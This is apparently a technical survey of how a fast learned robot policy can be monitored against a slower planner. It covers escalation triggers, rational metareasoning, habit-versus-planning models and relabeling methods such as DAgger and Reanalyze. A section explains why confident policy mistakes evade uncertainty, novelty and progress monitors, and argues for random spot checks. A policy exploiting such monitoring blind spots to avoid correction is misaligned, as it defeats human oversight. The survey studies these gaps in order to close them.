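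On a simulated running robot, the TubeDAgger policy learned the task after an average of 84 switches, compared with 536 for LazyDAgger and 109 for EnsembleDAgger. But its final reward was lower, at 9,135, compared with 10,197 for LazyDAgger and 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger. On a simpler balancing task, all three methods earned the maximum reward, and TubeDAgger needed 32 switches, while LazyDAgger needed 1,426 and EnsembleDAgger needed 284.

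The method must match the robot's current state to the right moment of the tube. Otherwise, if the hospital robot waited a minute for a lift, it would count as outside the tube even if it was behaving well. The tube must also be wide enough that the supervisor isn't in control most of the time, but narrow enough that the policy's mistakes are corrected.

A sudden change of control can be dangerous because the new commands may unbalance a moving robot. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) blends the supervisor's action with those of ten policies, giving the supervisor more weight when the policies are uncertain or their actions differ greatly from the supervisor's. It also trains the policies to keep the spread of their actions within the threshold, and adds slowly varying noise so that training covers more situations. In three simulated tasks, the resulting policies withstood disturbances better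 than those from EnsembleDAgger. After 30 minutes of training with a human supervisor, a four-legged robot scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 attempts.

Blending is less suitable when the supervisor is a planner. The planner must still search at every step, and blending a left turn with a right turn can steer the robot into the cart. A planner can instead avoid jerky takeovers by starting its search from the robot's current speed and penalizing abrupt movements.

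### A planner that restores progress

*Back on Track*, a Stanford paper, hands control to the planner when it detects a loss of progress. Its main policy is π0.5, a large network that moves a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. The planner didn't train this policy, so the results show how well a handover works, not whether a policy still follows its source planner.

For each task, the researchers recorded 200 runs of the policy and labelled each one only as a success or a failure. From these runs they trained a value estimate V:

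V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ min(l(s), V(s′))

The term l(s) is −1 in a state where the task is complete and +1 in any other, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A state n steps before success has the value 1 − 2γⁿ⁺¹. If γ were 0.99, the value would be about 0.28 a hundred steps before success and −0.79 ten steps before. In a run that fails, the value stays at +1.

The monitor averages the estimates of five networks over the last three steps and triggers the planner when the average is above a threshold. The threshold falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the first 120 steps, since even a successful run starts far from its goal. Without this schedule, the success rate fell by 8.5 points on a set of four tasks.

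The planner starts from the policy's proposed movements, tries variations of them in a learned world model, and picks the sequence with the lowest total V over the predicted states. V estimates how close the policy itself is to succeeding, so the planner is searching for a state from which the policy can finish the task. The arm carries out the first five movements, and control then returns to the policy unless the monitor triggers again.

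The researchers tested the system on ten simulated tasks at a kitchen table, such as opening a drawer or putting a bottle on a rack. The policy normally succeeds in 98 percent of attempts, so they made the tasks harder by shifting the arm and the objects. Over 3,000 trials, the policy alone succeeded in 72.6 percent and the policy with the planner in 81.5 percent. They compared the system with other methods on four of the tasks:

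| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 65.2% |
| TD3+BC, a replacement policy trained on the recorded runs | 39.6% |
| IQL, another replacement trained on the recorded runs | 42.2% |
| LatentSafe, with a learned fallback policy instead of a planner | 59.2% |
| Original policy retrained on its successful runs | 78.2% |
| Policy with monitor and planner | 80.9% |

LatentSafe shows that a poor fallback can be worse than none. In the bottle-rack task, the fallback rescued 7 runs that would have failed but caused 80 failures in runs that would have succeeded. Retraining worked nearly as well as the planner, but it required access to all 3.3 billion of the policy's parameters.

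The planner helped most when the instruction was to open the middle drawer. The policy often reached for the top one, and the planner moved the arm back toward the lower drawers, raising success from 66.7 to 93.7 percent. When the arm had to put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, success was slightly lower with the planner (79.3 percent) than with the policy alone (80.3 percent). The world model sometimes predicted a successful grasp that didn't happen, and the arm knocked the bottle over.

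The researchers also tested a real arm on opening a lunchbox with a cloth lid. On its own, the policy succeeded in 40 percent of 120 trials. With the planner, it succeeded in 60 percent of 50 trials. One round of planning took 108 milliseconds, less than the 180 milliseconds the policy needed to propose its own movements. Escalating to the planner adds relatively little delay when the policy is this slow and the search is this short.

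### False alarms and misses

In the simulated trials, the researchers ran every episode both with and without the planner, from the same starting position and with the same random numbers. The two runs were identical until the monitor triggered, so the monitor's errors can be counted. The counts of triggered and quiet trials below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | Policy alone failed (822 trials) | Policy alone succeeded (2,178 trials) |
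|---|---|---|
| Monitor triggered | 94% (773 trials) | 16% (348 trials) |
| Monitor stayed quiet | 6% (49 trials) | 84% (1,830 trials) |
| Planner changed the outcome | 369 rescued | 102 broken |

The monitor missed few failures, but the planner recovered from fewer than half of the ones the monitor detected. All 20 failures with the lunchbox came after at least one trigger, so preventing them would have required better corrections from the planner, not a more sensitive monitor.

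False alarms do more damage when the policy is good, because there are more successes to lose. The planner rescued 44.9 percent of failures and turned 4.7 percent of successes into failures. If those rates held for a policy that fails once in 100 trips, then in 10,000 trips the planner would rescue about 45 and ruin about 464. Rescues and losses would balance at a policy failure rate of about 9.4 percent.

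The rates can vary, though. In the stove task, where the policy succeeded in 98 percent of trials, the monitor triggered in only 5 of 300 trials, and the planner caused none of those to fail. Engineers should therefore remeasure both kinds of error for each task and each version of the policy, and count how many successes the takeovers turn into failures.

### What to do when they disagree

After a trigger, the software runs the planner and may find a real disagreement. It then has four options:

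- **Follow the planner.** This makes sense when the policy's regret is well above the noise floor and the world model is reliable in this kind of state. The wine bottle shows what can happen when it isn't.
- **Search for longer.** Braun's short and long chess searches chose different moves in more than a quarter of positions, so some disagreements come from a search that stopped too early. Whether the extra time is worth it depends on what is at stake.
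- **Take a safe default.** If the robot has to act before the search ends, it can use the backup sequence of Hose and colleagues. Biré and colleagues warn that an immediate takeover may be impossible or dangerous in real time. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a robot standing in a doorway can block a patient's bed.
- **Ask a person.** This is the right choice when the objective can't settle the question, as with two routes that score the same but pass different rooms.

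Suppose the hospital robot is two seconds from a junction during visiting hours, and repeated runs of the planner usually differ by less than 0.5 points. The policy selects left, which has an expected cost of 10 points, but a quick search finds that going right has an expected cost of 7. A longer search gives the same result, so the robot goes right. If the longer search had reduced the gap to 0.2 points, the robot could have followed its policy. If neither search had finished in time, the robot should have stopped before the junction, where people could get past it.

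A system can also learn when to hand control back to the planner. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the use of an expert, which can be a planner, and predicts that the expert's share of decisions should fall to zero as the learner catches up. This is sensible for training, where the aim is to earn more reward with less use of the expert. If the same method were used as a safeguard, it would remove the planner just when people had begun to trust the policy, so engineers should set a minimum share of decisions that the planner always checks.

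### Why a confident mistake triggers nothing

Suppose further training has made the policy turn left at that junction even during visiting hours. A classifier trained on the earlier version still predicts agreement with the planner, because that version turned right. If all the networks in an ensemble went through the same further training, they all choose left, so the ensemble's uncertainty is low. The corridor is familiar, so novelty is low too. The robot usually reaches the ward, so neither the risk score nor a progress monitor raises an alarm. None of these monitors calls the planner, so the regret of 3 points on every trip goes undetected.

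In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied a similar mistake in CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. A second network, trained on the test levels, acted as the expert and supplied an action whenever the agent asked for help.

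Five triggers based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action all improved the results, but the agent rarely requested help near the coin. Most requests came at the far right wall, after it had made the mistake. Across 1,000 levels, requesting help at random times worked better than all five triggers at the same rate of requests. It also did about as well as triggers based on unusual observations.

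To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further triggers directly on the test levels. The first, which received the game's image, requested help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received the agent's internal features, requested help 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent. This second trigger had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's features seemed to contain no information about the coin itself, so a trigger using them could not respond to it.

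SafeDAgger's classifier has the same weakness, since its only input is the policy's own internal features. A hospital robot's trigger should have direct access to the sensors, the time of day and the map, including details the policy may have learned to ignore. Engineers should also train the trigger on the planner's choices in states the current policy visits. The agents in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) could not be trained this way, because they had no contact with the expert while learning when to yield control.

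Even a better trigger can miss a mistake that is missing from its training data. Some escalations should therefore be random, like spot checks, even when every score is low. If 1 percent of trips were escalated at random, escalation would expose the wrong left turn after an average of 100 trips that include it.

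## Deciding when search is worth its cost

The escalation systems described so far compare a score with a threshold that engineers chose themselves or derived from a budget. *Rational metareasoning*, a theory that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in the late 1980s, replaces that threshold with a calculation. The agent estimates how much a search would improve its decision and searches only if that improvement outweighs the time and computation required. This makes good use of a planner's time when the estimates are right. Whether it can also catch drift depends on where the estimates come from.

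### The value of a computation

For a computation c, such as one search, the *value of computation* is

VOC(c) = E[max Q′(a)] − max Q(a) − cost(c)

Q(a) is the agent's current estimate of how well action a will score, and Q′(a) is its estimate after the computation. The agent can't know the result in advance, so E averages over the results it considers possible. In a single decision, search helps only when it changes which action the agent chooses.

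Suppose the hospital robot reaches a junction and has to stand still for 0.6 seconds to search. Its objective subtracts one point per minute, so searching loses 0.01 points. The robot estimates a 10 percent chance that the search would reverse its choice, and a reversal would save 12 seconds, or 0.2 points. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 points, twice the loss from standing still, so the search is worthwhile.

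If the policy instead estimates a 0.1 percent chance of a reversal, the expected gain falls to 0.0002 points, a fiftieth of the cost, and the same rule skips the search. The rule skips it even if the estimate is wrong and a search would reverse the choice every time.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applied the idea to Othello. Its program picked search steps in order of estimated value, and it clearly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from better choices about what to compute.

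### Thinking as a series of decisions

A search consists of many small computations, and after each one the agent can stop or go on. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, describe this as a *metalevel decision process*. It has the same parts as an ordinary decision problem, but they describe the agent's thinking instead of the world:

- The state is the list of results that the agent has computed so far.
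- The actions are to run one more computation or to stop.
- Each computation costs c. When the agent stops, it receives the expected score of the action that then looks best.

The best search rule maximizes the expected score of the final choice minus cN, where N is the number of computations and c is the penalty for each one. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations under this rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For example, if perfect information would improve a decision by 0.5 points on average and c is 0.01, the average is at most 50 computations.

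A single decision can take much longer than the average. In one example, the first action succeeds half the time, and the second has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the second action doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. If simulations are fast enough, the agent should keep simulating as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by no more than one, which can continue for any number of simulations.

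Most tree-search programs don't solve this problem. They choose simulations with formulas adapted from *bandit problems*, in which a gambler pays for every pull of a slot machine while learning which machine is best. Hay and colleagues point out that simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so these formulas assign too few simulations to moves that look weak. The formulas also have no stopping rule, so engineers fix the number of simulations in advance, such as 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero.

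### The one-step approximation

Solving the metalevel process exactly usually takes too much computation. The common shortcut is the *myopic* rule, which values each computation as if it were the last. This rule can miss cases where several computations are worth doing together but none is worth doing alone.

For example, the robot could take a back route that saves 2 points if two junctions are both clear and loses 2 points if either is blocked. Each junction has a 50 percent chance of being clear, and predicting the state of either one takes 0.1 points' worth of time. Without predictions, the back route loses an average of 1 point, so the robot plans to avoid it. If it predicts that the first junction is clear, the back route breaks even, so the robot still has no reason to switch. The first prediction therefore has a myopic value of −0.1, and the robot never makes it.

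A robot that thinks two steps ahead would make the first prediction and, if the junction is clear, the second. A quarter of the time, it would find both junctions clear and save 2 points, for an expected gain of 0.5. The predictions subtract an average of 0.15 points, so the pair is worth 0.35.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule continues computing, the best rule for the same beliefs does too. The myopic rule can therefore stop earlier than the best rule, but never later. A safeguard based on the myopic rule would err in the more dangerous direction, by skipping searches that were worth the computation.

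An agent also can't choose computations by giving each a fixed score and running the highest, because a computation's value depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose route A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 points, route B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out the true value of either subtracts 0.2 points. If those are the only routes, the robot should examine A first. If there is also a third route with a known value of 1 point, the robot should examine B first.

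### Estimating the value while the agent acts

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents for which thinking has side effects, such as a drone that has to counteract gravity while it plans. At each step, the agent either takes the action its current plan recommends or runs the planner for one more cycle. The value of computation is the expected total cost if the agent acts now minus the expected total cost if it thinks first.

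"Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty" proves that finding the best way to divide time between thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to completion. This is still impractical, because the calculation can take longer than the planning it is meant to save. The agent would also have to decide how long to spend on this calculation, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on.

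The practical method tracks how the planner's estimates change. The planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action, recommends the action with the lowest bound, and lowers the bounds as it works. The method assumes that in the next cycle each bound will drop by a random fraction, between 0 and 1, of its previous drop, and that this fraction is the same for every bound.

For example, the bound for turning left might be 10 points after a drop of 0.5, and the bound for turning right 11 after a drop of 3. If each bound's next drop is a fraction ρ of its last one, the next bounds are 10 − 0.5ρ and 11 − 3ρ. Right then has the lower bound, and becomes the better choice, when ρ is above 0.4. If ρ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance of a reversal is 60 percent. Being able to switch gains 0.45 points on average, so another cycle is worth running if the penalty for running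 it is less than that.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 100 × 100 grid with winds that pushed the agent. In one version, the agent stayed in place while it planned, and the method beat even the best-tuned fixed schedule of planning. In another, the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it planned. There, planning for one to three cycles at the start and then acting was nearly optimal. With their method, the agent sometimes planned for longer, drifted into states for which it had no earlier bounds, and had to plan again. Looking several cycles ahead made the results worse because prediction errors built up.

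The estimate is useful for monitoring because it comes from the planner's progress, so the policy's confidence can't lower it. However, the planner has to run for at least one cycle in each new state to produce it, which is practical for choosing a corridor but computationally demanding for making ten steering decisions a second.

### Allowing for later thinking

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) begins with an example of two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five. Each box contains an unknown amount of money, and a visitor picks a room and then takes one box. The rooms are equally good if the visitor has to choose a box blindly, but the room with five is better if the visitor can look inside the boxes before taking one.

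If the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars, a visitor who chooses blindly expects 50 dollars in either room. A visitor who can look first expects about 67 dollars from two boxes and 83 from five. Sezener and Dayan call the value of the blind choice *static*, because it assumes no further computation, and the value of the informed choice *dynamic*, because it assumes that the agent will resolve all its uncertainty before choosing. The true value for an agent with limited time to think lies between the two.

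The distinction matters when a planner hands control back, because a plan such as taking the narrow gap between trolleys relies on later searches that may never happen. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, gives a similar example of a chess player who is short of time and avoids a complicated move because they won't be able to work out its consequences. An escalated search should score each action by what the robot can achieve with whichever controller acts next. The planner in *Back on Track* did this using an estimate of the policy's chances of success.

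Sezener and Dayan also correct a common version of the formula, which counts a computation as useful only if it might change the next action. That version misses computations that find a better follow-up to the action the agent already prefers. They prove that a program using their version finds the best action given unlimited simulations, while one using the common version with static values may not.

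Sezener and Dayan tested static and dynamic versions of their method on a small form of peg solitaire, in which the player tries to remove as many pegs as possible. The static version did best when the program could run only a few simulations. With many simulations, the dynamic version matched the strongest competing method. Both versions can take a lot of computation, so Sezener and Dayan recommend them mainly where each simulation does too.

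### Learning which computations to run

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) reduces the computation needed to estimate a computation's value by learning the estimate. Before costs, that value normally lies between the computation's myopic value and the value of perfect information. The method therefore takes a weighted average of these two values and the value of knowing everything about the options that the computation concerns, then subtracts a multiple of the cost. Training adjusts the weights to get the best results on simulated problems.

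The method was compared with other rules on two tasks. In the first, the agent simulated several options before choosing one. In the second, it examined the rewards along the branches of a tree before choosing a path. The scores are average rewards minus a penalty for computation, and those for the second task are per step of the path.

| Rule for thinking | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
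|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| "Blinkered" (considers later computations about the same option) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |
| Best possible | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large trees |

The learned rule came within 1 percent of the best possible score on the first task. Computing as much as possible did very badly on both tasks, because the agent spent computation on results it didn't need.

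Callaway and colleagues also simulated an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, and the learned rule takes a few milliseconds to choose the next one. The rule led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. The time it took to choose was negligible only because the simulations were so long, so a robot whose whole search takes 100 milliseconds would have less to gain.

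These experiments are small. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent studies use greedy or approximate solutions or are limited to small problems, although it extends the exact approach to larger problems. The learned rule also assumes that the agent has an accurate model of what information its computations will provide.

### When information is worth having

A simpler rule is to search wherever the agent is most uncertain. Triggers based on doubt or novelty do roughly this, and many search methods choose the computation with the highest *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the best decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, July 2026) works out when this rule gives the right answer.

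If an agent has to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, information gain equals the myopic value of computation, ignoring the resources the computation uses. If the agent has to choose an action and the penalty is regret, the two quantities can differ by any factor. Tuisov proves this with a decision that has two independent parts, one uncertain but unimportant and the other nearly certain but important.

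On the hospital robot's route, the unimportant part could be which side of a laundry cart is quicker. The odds are even, and a wrong guess loses 0.01 points. The important part could be whether a lift is out of service. There is a 5 percent chance that it is, and a wrong guess either way loses 1 point.

| Question | Information gain | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Which side of the cart? | 1 bit | 0.005 points |
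| Is the lift working? | 0.29 bits | 0.05 points |

A robot that maximizes information gain would study the cart, although checking the lift is worth ten times as much.

A low information gain does set a limit on the value. If the loss depends only on the quantity that the computation informs the agent about, and no mistake can lose more than L points, then

value before costs ≤ L × √(I / 2)

where I is the information gain in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). This limit rarely justifies skipping a search when a mistake is serious. With L at 20 points, the penalty for a collision, and a search cost of 0.01 points, the information gain would have to be below 0.0000005 nats before the limit alone showed that the search wasn't worthwhile.

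Tuisov notes that all of this requires the agent to have a model of what computations might reveal before it runs them. If the model is wrong, the agent can rank the computations in the wrong order.

### Habit and planning in the brain

Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction in animals between a *goal-directed* system, which predicts the outcomes of actions as a planner does, and a *habitual* system, which responds quickly using learned values and so resembles a reactive policy. In the usual models, however, the habitual system learns these values from past rewards rather than by copying the goal-directed system.

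Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the system with the less uncertain estimate of an action's value controls the decision. Early in training, the habitual system's estimates are based on little experience, so the planner controls the decision. With practice, the habitual system's estimates become more certain, while the planner's stay somewhat uncertain because it can't search every possibility. This would explain why rats that have pressed a lever for a long time often keep pressing it after they no longer want the food.

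Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, objected that in this model the planner runs all the time, even when the habit selects the action. Relying on habit would then save no time, yet people and animals respond faster as they learn a task. The full EnsembleDAgger rule has the same problem, because it also runs the planner all the time.

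Their own model decides whether to plan before any planning takes place. The habitual system stores a probability distribution over the value of each action, and the model calculates how much the animal would gain on average from learning the true value. It plans if

value of perfect information > R × τ

where R is the animal's average reward per second and τ is the time that planning takes. The right-hand side is the reward the animal gives up while it thinks.

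Suppose an animal's habitual system values one lever at 5 points and another at 4, but gives the second a 25 percent chance of really being worth 6. Learning the second lever's true value would improve the choice by 1 point a quarter of the time, an expected gain of 0.25. If the animal earns 0.1 points a second and planning takes two seconds, planning forgoes 0.2 points, which is less than the expected gain, so the animal plans. If experience lowers the chance to 1 percent, the expected gain falls to 0.01 and the animal acts on habit.

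In the simulations, an animal with 40 rounds of training changed its behaviour as soon as the food lost its value. An animal with 240 rounds had stopped planning after about 100, so it carried on as before. Because the test provided no food, its average reward gradually fell, so time spent planning meant less lost reward, and the values of its two options moved closer together. Eventually planning was worth the time again and the animal changed its behaviour, after a delay that depended on the habitual system's own experience.

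Several observations fit this account. Rats pause at a maze junction and look each way before choosing, and they do this less after long training. Rats offered two equally valuable levers at the same time keep responding to changes in the food's value even after extensive practice, as the model predicts when neither habit is clearly better. The model fits reaction times less well. It predicts a linear rise with the number of choices, but in unpracticed people reaction times rise with the logarithm of that number.

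Later experiments support the idea of two partly separate systems more than they support either formula. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald et al., 2013) found that disrupting an area of the right frontal cortex made people rely more on habit. Disrupting the matching area on the left impaired planning only in people with low working memory. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024) replicated evidence of a brain signal that appears to shift control according to each system's uncertainty, and found that part of the circuit was weaker in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

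*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* argues that a general split between goal-dependent and goal-independent behaviour is unhelpful, and that researchers should instead ask which parts of an action depend on goals. Keramati and colleagues also assumed that planning reveals an action's true value, but this is often false for an animal in a new place or a robot with a flawed world model.

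In Keramati and colleagues' model, the habitual system estimates what planning would gain, so information that reaches only the planner can't change the estimate. They give spoken instructions as an example. This limitation applies directly to monitoring a policy. If a robot used this kind of arbitration, lowering the collision penalty in its planner's objective would give it no new reason to plan.

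### Language models that learn when to think

A language model can also spend more or less computation on a question, by writing a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before it answers. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to do this according to the value of computation. The reward for a chain of reasoning z on a question x with correct answer y is

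log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − 0.1 × (number of tokens in z)

where a token is a short piece of text. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and the third is the cost. In each round of training, the model wrote four chains per question, and the researchers kept those with above-average rewards and trained the model to reproduce them.

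The new method used fewer tokens than STaR, which keeps any reasoning chain that leads to the correct answer. Averaged over tests of science, common sense, mathematics and logic, a model with 8 billion parameters used 146 tokens per answer with the new method and 215 with STaR. Its accuracy was 63.5 percent with the new method and 61.9 percent with STaR, a difference within the margin of error. A smaller model used 171 tokens instead of 223. Its chains were up to 50 percent shorter on questions it could already answer without reasoning than on the others, so it had learned to adjust their length to the question rather than shorten them all equally.

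The formula requires the correct answer, so it can be used only during training. Afterwards, the model decides how long to reason without calculating the value of doing so. Training has amortized the decision to think, so that decision can drift like any other learned behaviour, and a model may stop reasoning about a kind of question that has become harder.

### Efficient search and the search for drift

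Most of these methods use the agent's own beliefs to decide whether to search. That is reasonable for getting the best performance from limited compute, but drift can change those beliefs along with the agent's actions.

For the robot whose policy has learned to turn left during visiting hours, the regret is 3 points. If the policy's estimated chance of a reversal is 0.1 percent, the expected gain from a search is 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 points, less than the 0.01-point penalty for searching. The robot therefore skips the search on every trip, although each search would gain 2.99 points after the penalty. Because it never searches, it also never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

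The standard calculation values a search only by its effect on the current choice. It can be improved by including the benefit to later decisions, since engineers who discover a fault can correct it for every future trip. If the robot would make this turn 1,000 more times before its next retraining, one search has an expected gain of 0.001 × 3 × 1,000 = 3 points, which is 300 times its cost. Once a check finds no fault, another check at the same junction in the same conditions is worth less because a fault is less likely. This calculation therefore supports checking each common kind of decision a few times soon after every change to the policy.

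Whether to search still depends on the policy's confidence. At an estimated one-in-a-million chance of a reversal, the same search has an expected gain of 0.003 points even over 1,000 trips, so the robot skips it again. Engineers should therefore estimate the chance of a reversal from random spot checks of the current policy. If they run 3,000 random searches on decisions where the policy's estimate was 0.1 percent, they should find about three reversals, apart from those that the planner's own randomness would produce. If they find 30, the estimate is about ten times too low. At the corrected 1 percent, a search at the visiting-hours junction has an expected gain of 0.03 points on a single trip, and the robot runs it under the rule.

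Searches that the rule selects can't replace these random checks. The rule concentrates on low-confidence decisions, so its records contain few or no high-confidence ones. Reweighting the results can't correct for this, because many decisions had no chance of being checked. Most random checks are wasteful by the rule's criterion, because they confirm what the policy was about to do. Engineers should therefore give them a separate search budget that the software can't divert to low-confidence decisions.

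## Relabeling drifted states with the planner's choices

In relabeling, engineers retrain the policy on the planner's choices in the states the policy has reached. Spot checks and escalation can correct individual decisions, but they don't change the policy. If the planner stops the hospital robot from turning into the wrong corridor today, the policy will choose the same corridor tomorrow unless engineers retrain it.

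### Why small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a policy trained to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planner that could simulate the game exactly. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its examples never showed Mario standing right against one. The trained policy often got stuck in that position. Collecting more of the planner's games didn't help, because they contained the same kinds of states.

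A short calculation shows how much such errors can cost. Suppose that an episode has T decisions, that each step costs between 0 and 1 point, and that the policy disagrees with the planner in a share ε of the states the planner visits. Until its first disagreement, the policy follows the planner's path. The chance that it leaves the path at some point is at most Tε. After that it may be in states that the examples never covered, where it could lose a point on every remaining step, or up to T points. Therefore

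extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With 100 decisions and a disagreement rate of 0.1 percent, the policy has about a 10 percent chance of losing up to 100 points, so the bound is 10 points. Doubling the episode to 200 decisions raises the bound to 40 points. Ross and colleagues point to problems where the loss grows this fast.

The bound is much lower if ε is the disagreement rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. By the performance-difference identity, the policy's loss then comes only from its regret at those disagreements. Let u be the most that one wrong action can lose if the planner makes every later decision. Then

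extra cost ≤ u × Tε

If u is 3 points, the bound is 0.3 points for 100 decisions and 0.6 for 200. The bound grows in proportion to T as long as u doesn't depend on T, which is true when the planner can recover from any single mistake within a few steps. For example, the planner can steer a robot back on course within seconds after it swings wide at a corner. But it can't recover if the robot drives down a staircase, so u may be as large as T, in which case the bound is T²ε again.

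### DAgger's loop

To get a low disagreement rate in its own states, a policy needs training examples from those states. DAgger collects them as follows:

1. The planner drives some trips, and engineers train a first policy on its choices.
2. The policy drives, and the software records the states it reaches.
3. The planner searches from each recorded state to find what it would have done there. The robot doesn't carry out these choices.
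4. Engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones.
5. They retrain the policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, they keep whichever version of the policy did best in validation.

Keeping the earlier examples prevents each new policy from fitting only the latest states. The proof also relies on it, because policies that each fit all the data so far do nearly as well, on average, as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the sequence has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error that a single policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the states collected. This version of the guarantee assumes unlimited trips in each round and a strongly convex training loss, which is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point.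 The loss of a deep network doesn't have that shape, so for modern policies the result is only a guide.

In the Mario experiment, 20 rounds of 5,000 states required about 100,000 planner decisions. The resulting policy travelled an average of 2,980 units through stages about 4,250 long. The average rose to 3,030 when the planner made some of the decisions during data collection, with its share halving each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this, the early policies filled the data with nearly identical states in which Mario was stuck. In a racing game with a human expert, the policy trained by plain imitation kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it learned from, while DAgger's policy never fell off after 15 rounds.

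Engineers shouldn't run a half-trained policy on a hospital ward to collect examples of its mistakes. They would instead run step 2 in a simulator or use a variant with a takeover trigger, such as SafeDAgger.

### When plain imitation does as well

The T²ε bound treats the error rate as fixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the error rate can fall as episodes get longer, because a longer episode contains more examples. They studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, a close relative of the cross-entropy in AlphaGo Zero's training. Summed over an episode, this loss measures the probability the policy gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions. A policy that fits n episodes well therefore departs from the expert in at most a share of about log|Π|/n of episodes, where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. This limit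 doesn't depend on T. Each such episode loses at most T points, so the total points lost grow only linearly with T, even without DAgger.

The result requires an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, a policy that uses the same weights at every step, and a network that can represent the expert exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the possible reward didn't grow with episode length.

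Many distilled planners don't meet these conditions. Planners often sample their candidate actions at random, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the expert acts randomly. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues also couldn't fit Stockfish exactly. DAgger is still useful for such policies, but a long task alone doesn't necessarily make plain imitation fail.

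### Reanalyze and outdated labels

DAgger assumes that the planner stays the same. In systems such as AlphaGo Zero, the network guides the search, so the planner changes whenever the network does. Targets from early in training may come from a much weaker search.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own world model instead of starting with the rules. A version called MuZero Reanalyze returns to stored states and searches them again with the latest network. The new search supplied the policy target in 80 percent of training updates. Because the targets stayed current, MuZero Reanalyze could use each stored state about 20 times as often as standard MuZero.

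On 57 Atari games with 200 million frames of experience each, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median score of 731 percent of a human tester's, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier method. The ordinary version of MuZero reached 2,041 percent but used 20 billion frames. Reanalyze therefore reduces the experience needed but not the search, because every new target takes a full search of 50 simulations in Atari or 800 in board games.

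DAgger adds missing states to the data, while Reanalyze updates the labels on states already stored. If the robot has never stopped beside the laundry carts, its data contain no example of how to leave, and searching the old states again won't produce one. DAgger fills that gap by letting the policy drive. If the hospital lowers the collision penalty, the stored trips may already include every relevant junction, but their labels are still "turn right." Reanalyze searches those states again with the new objective and changes the labels to "turn left," without any new trips.

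Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, applied this idea to training entirely on stored games. A network that copied the recorded actions had a median normalised score of 54. A network trained on targets from repeated searches of the same games scored 203 on its own and 265 with search.

Relabeling can improve so much on the recorded behaviour because the new policy target for a state depends only on a search from that state, not on the recorded action, which may have been poor. The value target depends more on the recordings. In the Atari tests, it included the next five recorded rewards, which partly reflect the old policy's behaviour. The world model also depends on the recordings. If an action never appears in them, the model can't learn what reward it brings, and the search may misjudge it.

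### Cheaper relabeling

Xuan, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ReZero*, reduced the cost of Reanalyze in two ways. ReZero searches each stored episode backwards, starting with the last state. Once it has a value for the state at step t + 1, it knows roughly what the recorded action at step t leads to:

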